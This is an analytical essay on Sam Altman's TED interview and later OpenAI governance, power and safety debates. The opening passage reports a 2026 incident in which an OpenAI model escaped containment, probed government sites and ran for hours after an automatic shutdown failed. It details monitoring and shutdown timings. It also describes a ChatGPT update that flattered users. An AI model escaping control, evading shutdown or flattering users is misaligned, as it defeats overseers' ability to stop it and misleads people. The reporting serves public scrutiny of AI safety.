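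OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said it had counted on the model being unable to reach the internet and on monitoring to catch it if it did.

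OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. The security improvements it announced in August had lasted about a month. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

On 18 November OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central system called Control Room can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that it cuts off the output at the source, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay occurs because stored permissions take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

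This is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic system gives the order. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. A stop could therefore come an hour after the first sign of trouble, and the 35 seconds would hardly matter. For an escape to the internet, OpenAI has now removed the human decision and detection stops the job automatically, which is the step that failed in September.

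### From a licence to outside testing

Anderson reminded Altman that he had once asked the US Senate for a safety agency. In May 2023 Altman had proposed that the agency license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Altman replied that he had "learned more about how the government works" and no longer thought this was quite the right policy. He still wanted external safety testing for very advanced models, perhaps under a scheme the companies set up themselves.

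Four weeks later, on 8 May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate again. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America adopted a European-style system in which the government had to approve AI in advance, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". This did not contradict his comments at TED about outside testing, because a test only produces a result, and somebody still has to decide what happens when a model fails. His answer conflicts much more clearly with his 2023 proposal, because a licence that an agency can refuse is a form of prior approval.

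By late 2026 OpenAI had partly returned to its earlier position. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release, and for government measures to help keep the pace of development in line with safety.

OpenAI has also been in a dispute with its own staff over outside testing. On 9 October 2026 it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was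 how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work. Judging between them requires knowing what the researchers disclosed and what their instructions allowed. But the three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is right, and it would affect outside testers, who depend on what employees feel free to tell them.

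### Whether the race is inevitable

Near the end of the interview, Anderson put Tristan Harris's argument to Altman. As Anderson described it, the leaders of AI companies all believe that advanced AI is inevitable, so each concludes that the only choice is to try to win as responsibly as possible. Harris thinks this shared belief helps cause the danger. Anderson asked whether the companies could agree to slow down a little.

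Altman replied that companies slow down "all the time" because a product is not ready or not safe enough. He said that the developers talked to each other, with one exception he would not name, and that all of them cared a lot about safety. He considered the picture of a crazy race a caricature.

None of this quite answered Harris, because a company that delays its own product can still catch up afterwards, and its rivals need not wait. Earlier in the interview, Altman had also expressed the belief Harris was criticising. He called fear of AI "totally rational", but compared the technology to a discovery in physics, said "this is going to happen", and warned that people who held back would be overtaken by others who used AI.

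Harris's argument is strongest if every company would prefer a joint slowdown and keeps going only because it expects the others to. In that case a credible promise might be enough. But a company may prefer to race ahead while its rivals slow down, because the leader wins the customers and the investment. Then changing what people believe would not be enough, and someone would have to check that each company kept its word.

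Altman moved much closer to Harris's position in 2026. In September he backed a call from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. TechSpot reported that this had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law. Condon quoted President Trump telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

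In a company post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed common limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarised the post on 1 December. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind its competitors, and said its own pause put it at a disadvantage. This argument is much closer to Harris's view of the problem than Altman's answer at TED was. However, the proposal does not yet set the first threshold or specify how a company would pass the check.

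## The question of moral authority and the ring of power

Anderson had asked o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model that came with a $200-a-month subscription, for the most penetrating question he could put to Altman. After two minutes, it generated a question about who had granted Altman "(or anyone) the moral authority" to help create technology that could reshape the destiny of the species, and how he was "personally accountable" if he was wrong.

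Altman said that Anderson had been asking him versions of this question for half an hour, and asked, "What do you think?" The audience laughed and applauded. Anderson said he didn't know. He told two stories about Altman. In one, Altman was a visionary who had beaten Google with far fewer people, and in the other, he had abandoned openness for power, lost key colleagues and could not be trusted. Anderson then asked which "core values" could give the world confidence that Altman was entitled to so much power. That was an easier question, because a person can have excellent values even if nobody chose him or can remove him.

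Altman replied that some of the praise and some of the criticism were probably true. He said OpenAI's goal was to make AGI safe and distribute it for everyone's benefit, and that "it'd be hard to give us a bad grade on that". He said its tactics had changed because the founders had not expected to need a company or so much capital, and that it had made mistakes and would make more.

A good record suggests that Altman has used his power well, but it doesn't show who gave it to him. He could fairly have said that nobody grants inventors moral authority and that companies may build whatever the law allows, but a minute earlier he had withdrawn his support for licensing, which would have let a public body grant or refuse permission. He didn't answer the part about accountability, admitting to mistakes without naming anyone who could hold him responsible for them.

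### The promised open-weight model

Altman's only firm commitment in his reply was to release a capable open-weight model. He said OpenAI had been right to be cautious while it was unsure of the risks, but should now be "open sourcing more", and joked that Anderson would yell at him next year when somebody misused the result. Earlier in the interview, he had promised a model near the frontier and better than any open model then available. *Three Observations*, an essay he published in February 2025, had already mentioned "open-sourcing more" as a way to give people control over the technology.

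OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger one came close to o4-mini, a commercial model launched in April, so "near the frontier" was a reasonable description. How it compares with other open models depends on the date, because Chinese developers had improved theirs since April. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked gpt-oss-120b slightly behind the best Chinese models at its release.

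Publishing a model's weights gives up some power, because OpenAI cannot recall the copies or change how people use them. But OpenAI kept control of its most powerful models, which were still closed a year later, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in…*.

### The ring exchange

Anderson next showed the ring of power and said that Elon Musk thought it had corrupted Altman. Anderson added that the allegation "could be applied to Elon as well". Altman said he was considering a response. Anderson asked whether power and wealth made it impossible for technology executives to do the right thing, and whether Altman ever felt the ring.

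Altman again answered with a question, asking how Anderson thought he was doing "relative to other CEOs" who had gained a lot of power. The audience applauded. Anderson said that Altman was not rude or angry and that his personal conduct was impressive, though some people wondered whether it was the real him. Altman said he would take the feedback, then asked for an example of something he had done that showed corruption.

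When Altman asked for an example, Anderson cited OpenAI's move to a for-profit model. He said some people thought a desire for wealth had corrupted Altman, and that the change would make him "fabulously wealthy". But he immediately added that he didn't believe money was the motive. He thought Altman wanted to build "insanely cool" things, and worried that competition made it impossible to develop them at the right pace. He finished by asking what such power felt like. "Shockingly, the same as before," Altman said, because people get used to anything step by step. Altman never had to address the for-profit example, since Anderson had already excused him and changed the question.

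Musk's original remark was milder than Anderson's version. He made it at the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 29 November 2023, a week after Altman had returned from being fired by OpenAI's board. In the transcript from Rev (2023), Musk says he has mixed feelings about Altman, then says, "The ring of power can corrupt, and he has the ring of power." Musk was warning of a risk and did not say that Altman had given in to it. He also had an interest in the matter, having co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, as reported in Business Insider's *Elon Musk thinks OpenAI may have made a dangerous discovery* (2023).

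The same transcript supports Anderson's aside about Musk. The interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, asked Musk whether he should control satellites that countries at war depended on, and whether anybody had leverage over him. Musk said he had these powers because his companies had "executed very well", that users could go elsewhere if the products were bad, and that hundreds of regulators oversee his companies. Altman gave much the same defence at TED, citing his record and his users, but he had no comparable regulators to point to.

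### Eight examples from a critic

Mowshowitz took up Altman's request and listed eight examples of possible corruption. They mix documented events with Mowshowitz's judgements about motive.

| Charge | What is documented | What is judgement or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Moving OpenAI towards profit | OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and in 2025 was trying to convert it fully | Whether this broke promises to Musk. Altman says OpenAI needed the capital |
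| Taking the nonprofit's assets | OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control | "Theft" is Mowshowitz's word. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 |
| Defeating the board | Altman had said it mattered that the board could fire him. It did, and he returned in five days | Whether he had lied to the board. He later said he should have handled a dispute with one director more gracefully |
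| Removing opponents | Many senior safety staff resigned | Whether this amounted to a purge. Altman cites "different views" on safety |
| Going quiet about extinction | OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on superhuman AI, then dissolved the team | Whether he now talks as if such risks did not exist. At TED he named bioterrorism and loss of control |
| Turning against regulation | OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in 2024 | The reason. OpenAI said such rules should be federal |
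| Cutting corners on safety | Testers reported having much less time | Whether the tests became worse. OpenAI says automation made them more efficient |
| Playing down AGI | Altman has said AGI will matter less than people expect | Whether this is absurd, as Mowshowitz thinks. At TED Altman predicted very rapid change |

The charge about the board is the most serious, because it concerns whether anyone can overrule Altman. Several of the other charges show only that he changed his mind, which he may have done because he learned something. Most of the changes left OpenAI with more money or fewer restrictions, which is suspicious, but ordinary commercial competition would have the same effect. The open-weight release was a slight exception to this pattern.

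The list omits an example that may be better than most of its entries. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and OpenAI dropped it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take away such shares. He may have signed without reading closely, but OpenAI was threatening the people best placed to report misconduct.

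### Who can remove Altman

When the board fired Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said the decision "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust", according to Fortune (2023). Most of the staff threatened to leave, and the board could not keep the company together without Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had also voted to remove him but publicly regretted taking part. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman left the board. A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

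OpenAI completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft about 27 percent. The Foundation appoints and can remove the Group's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive.

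People can still fire Altman, but the two boards began with almost the same members, and Altman sat on both. Employees and investors other than Microsoft held nearly half of the company, so they had a strong financial reason to oppose a dismissal that might reduce its value, as they had in 2023. Altman received no shares in the restructuring, so Anderson's prediction that it would make him fabulously wealthy did not come true at that time.

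The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, obtained safety commitments before allowing OpenAI to restructure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, calls safety and security "the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived". It argues that the nonprofit must therefore answer for the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. This gives the public an institution to hold responsible, but the question generated by o1-pro was about Altman personally.

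Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, accusing them of betraying the charitable purpose for which he had given money. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the case continued. OpenAI countersued two days before the TED interview, accusing Musk of harassment, and that same week a group of former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's side. The lawsuit did not prevent the restructuring, which was still in place in September 2026.

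OpenAI has meanwhile tried to influence the liability laws that would apply to it. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* described its lobbying in Illinois as "a company writing rules to limit its own accountability". Such lobbying weakens Altman's case for trusting democratic institutions to restrain OpenAI, though it is legal and common among large companies.

### The red button

Anderson then showed a post by Altman about his newborn son and asked whether Altman would press an imaginary red button that would probably give the boy the most unbelievable life, but had a 10 percent chance of destroying him. "In the literal case, no," Altman said, adding that he did not feel he was doing that with his work. He said he had already cared about not destroying the world and "didn't need a kid for that part".

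He did not say where the comparison failed. He may think the risk is far below 10 percent, but he gave no figure, and even a 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

Altman may also have thought that his son would not be safe even if he left the button alone, since he had said earlier that AI was "going to happen" regardless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 10 percent if other companies build advanced AI without OpenAI, and 8 percent if OpenAI takes part and makes the field more careful. In that case, taking part is safer. But if OpenAI's presence makes everyone hurry and raises the risk to 12 percent, then by the same reasoning it should stop. The defence therefore depends on OpenAI's effect on its competitors, which Altman did not discuss in his answer.

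Altman's position is also harder than a parent's. A parent has some right to take risks on a child's behalf, such as by agreeing to an operation, but Altman's decisions affect other people's children, whose parents have not given him that right.

### Experts or users

Near the end, Anderson proposed a small summit of the best ethicists and technologists, together with Altman and his peers, to agree on safety lines for the whole world. In Coconote's transcript, Altman answers "Of course" when asked whether he would attend. The Singju Post's transcript omits this answer, which makes him sound less willing. In both, he then says he is "much more interested in what our hundreds of millions of users want". He said AI could talk to everybody on Earth and learn their collective preferences, so that decisions wouldn't be left to people "blessed by society to sit in a room", and the audience applauded.

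Altman's example was the new image generator. OpenAI had blocked it from producing many offensive pictures, then relaxed the limits because users objected and the company could not point to real-world harm. Altman said the "elites in the room" had misjudged what people wanted, and that he was proud of the change.

Users can judge well whether a chatbot refuses them too often, but they are less able to judge whether a model can help someone make a weapon, a technical question that no survey can settle. They also aren't the whole public. Someone depicted in an insulting picture may never have used ChatGPT, and most of the world did not use it in April 2025. The summit Anderson proposed had a similar weakness, since nobody would have elected its experts either, but it could at least have bound several companies to the same rule.

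Anderson objected that the actions of hundreds of millions of people have often had unintended consequences. "Also 100 people in a room making a decision," Altman replied. Anderson said that the crowd doesn't necessarily see where the next step could lead. Altman called this "totally accurate and totally right", and hoped that AI would make people wiser by asking them to consider other points of view before they chose. That might help, but OpenAI would train the AI, and so would strongly influence the preferences it was supposed to follow.

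Two weeks later, OpenAI followed its users' preferences with bad results. An update released on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that users in its trials had liked the new version, while some expert testers had felt that something was off. The company sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" could do great harm, which is close to what Anderson had told him.

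OpenAI later did more to ask people what they wanted. In August 2025 it published a survey of about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, and changed some of its rules as a result. OpenAI chose which preferences to adopt, so the survey consulted people without giving them authority over the rules. The Decoder reported that in 2026 OpenAI also called for an international body that could slow AI development. Such a body would be much closer to Anderson's summit than to a poll of users.

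### Altman on the ring, a year later

In April 2026 the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman, which NonZero Newsletter described as full of anonymous testimony that he was deceptive. The newsletter also mentioned a Wall Street Journal article on his financial conflicts of interest, published about a week later. Readers can't easily check anonymous accounts, but many similar ones from people who worked with him are harder to dismiss than one.

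A few days after the New Yorker article, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house at 3:45 in the morning. It bounced off and hurt nobody. Altman responded the same day with a family photograph and a blog post, which TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes at length. He called the article "incendiary" and suggested that it might have contributed to the attack. The Decoder reported that the attacker was probably motivated by fear of human extinction, which long predates the article.

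In the post, Altman admitted past mistakes and used Anderson's image himself. He wrote that AI had a "real 'ring of power' dynamic" and drove people to do crazy things, according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. At TED he had said that power felt the same as before, but now he described a temptation that affected his whole industry. He argued that no small group of companies should control AI.

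He made that argument repeatedly over the following months. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, presents a choice between power held by a few and power spread widely. The Decoder noted that he proposed giving everyone access to AGI but did not mention having many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain at the centre while claiming to decentralise power. This objection is strong because someone with a ChatGPT account can do more than before but has no vote on how OpenAI trains the model or who runs the company.

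In August Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he worried about a handful of companies or people controlling AI, and about AI escaping human control. But he said that people frightened by the second risk might give up "a lot of liberty for safety" and so help concentrate power. Wheatley took this as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The danger Altman described is real, since emergency powers are hard to take back, but his argument also suits a company that would rather avoid strict regulation.

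By September, Altman was saying that the world was right to be afraid of AI's power (Constantin, 2026, *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*). In October he told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. The headline of The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* mentions one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", which would give that firm something close to the ring of power.

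In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence on 30 November. The limits would restrain OpenAI as well as its rivals, provided that someone other than OpenAI could enforce them. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman wrote on X that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grew. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that this was a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".
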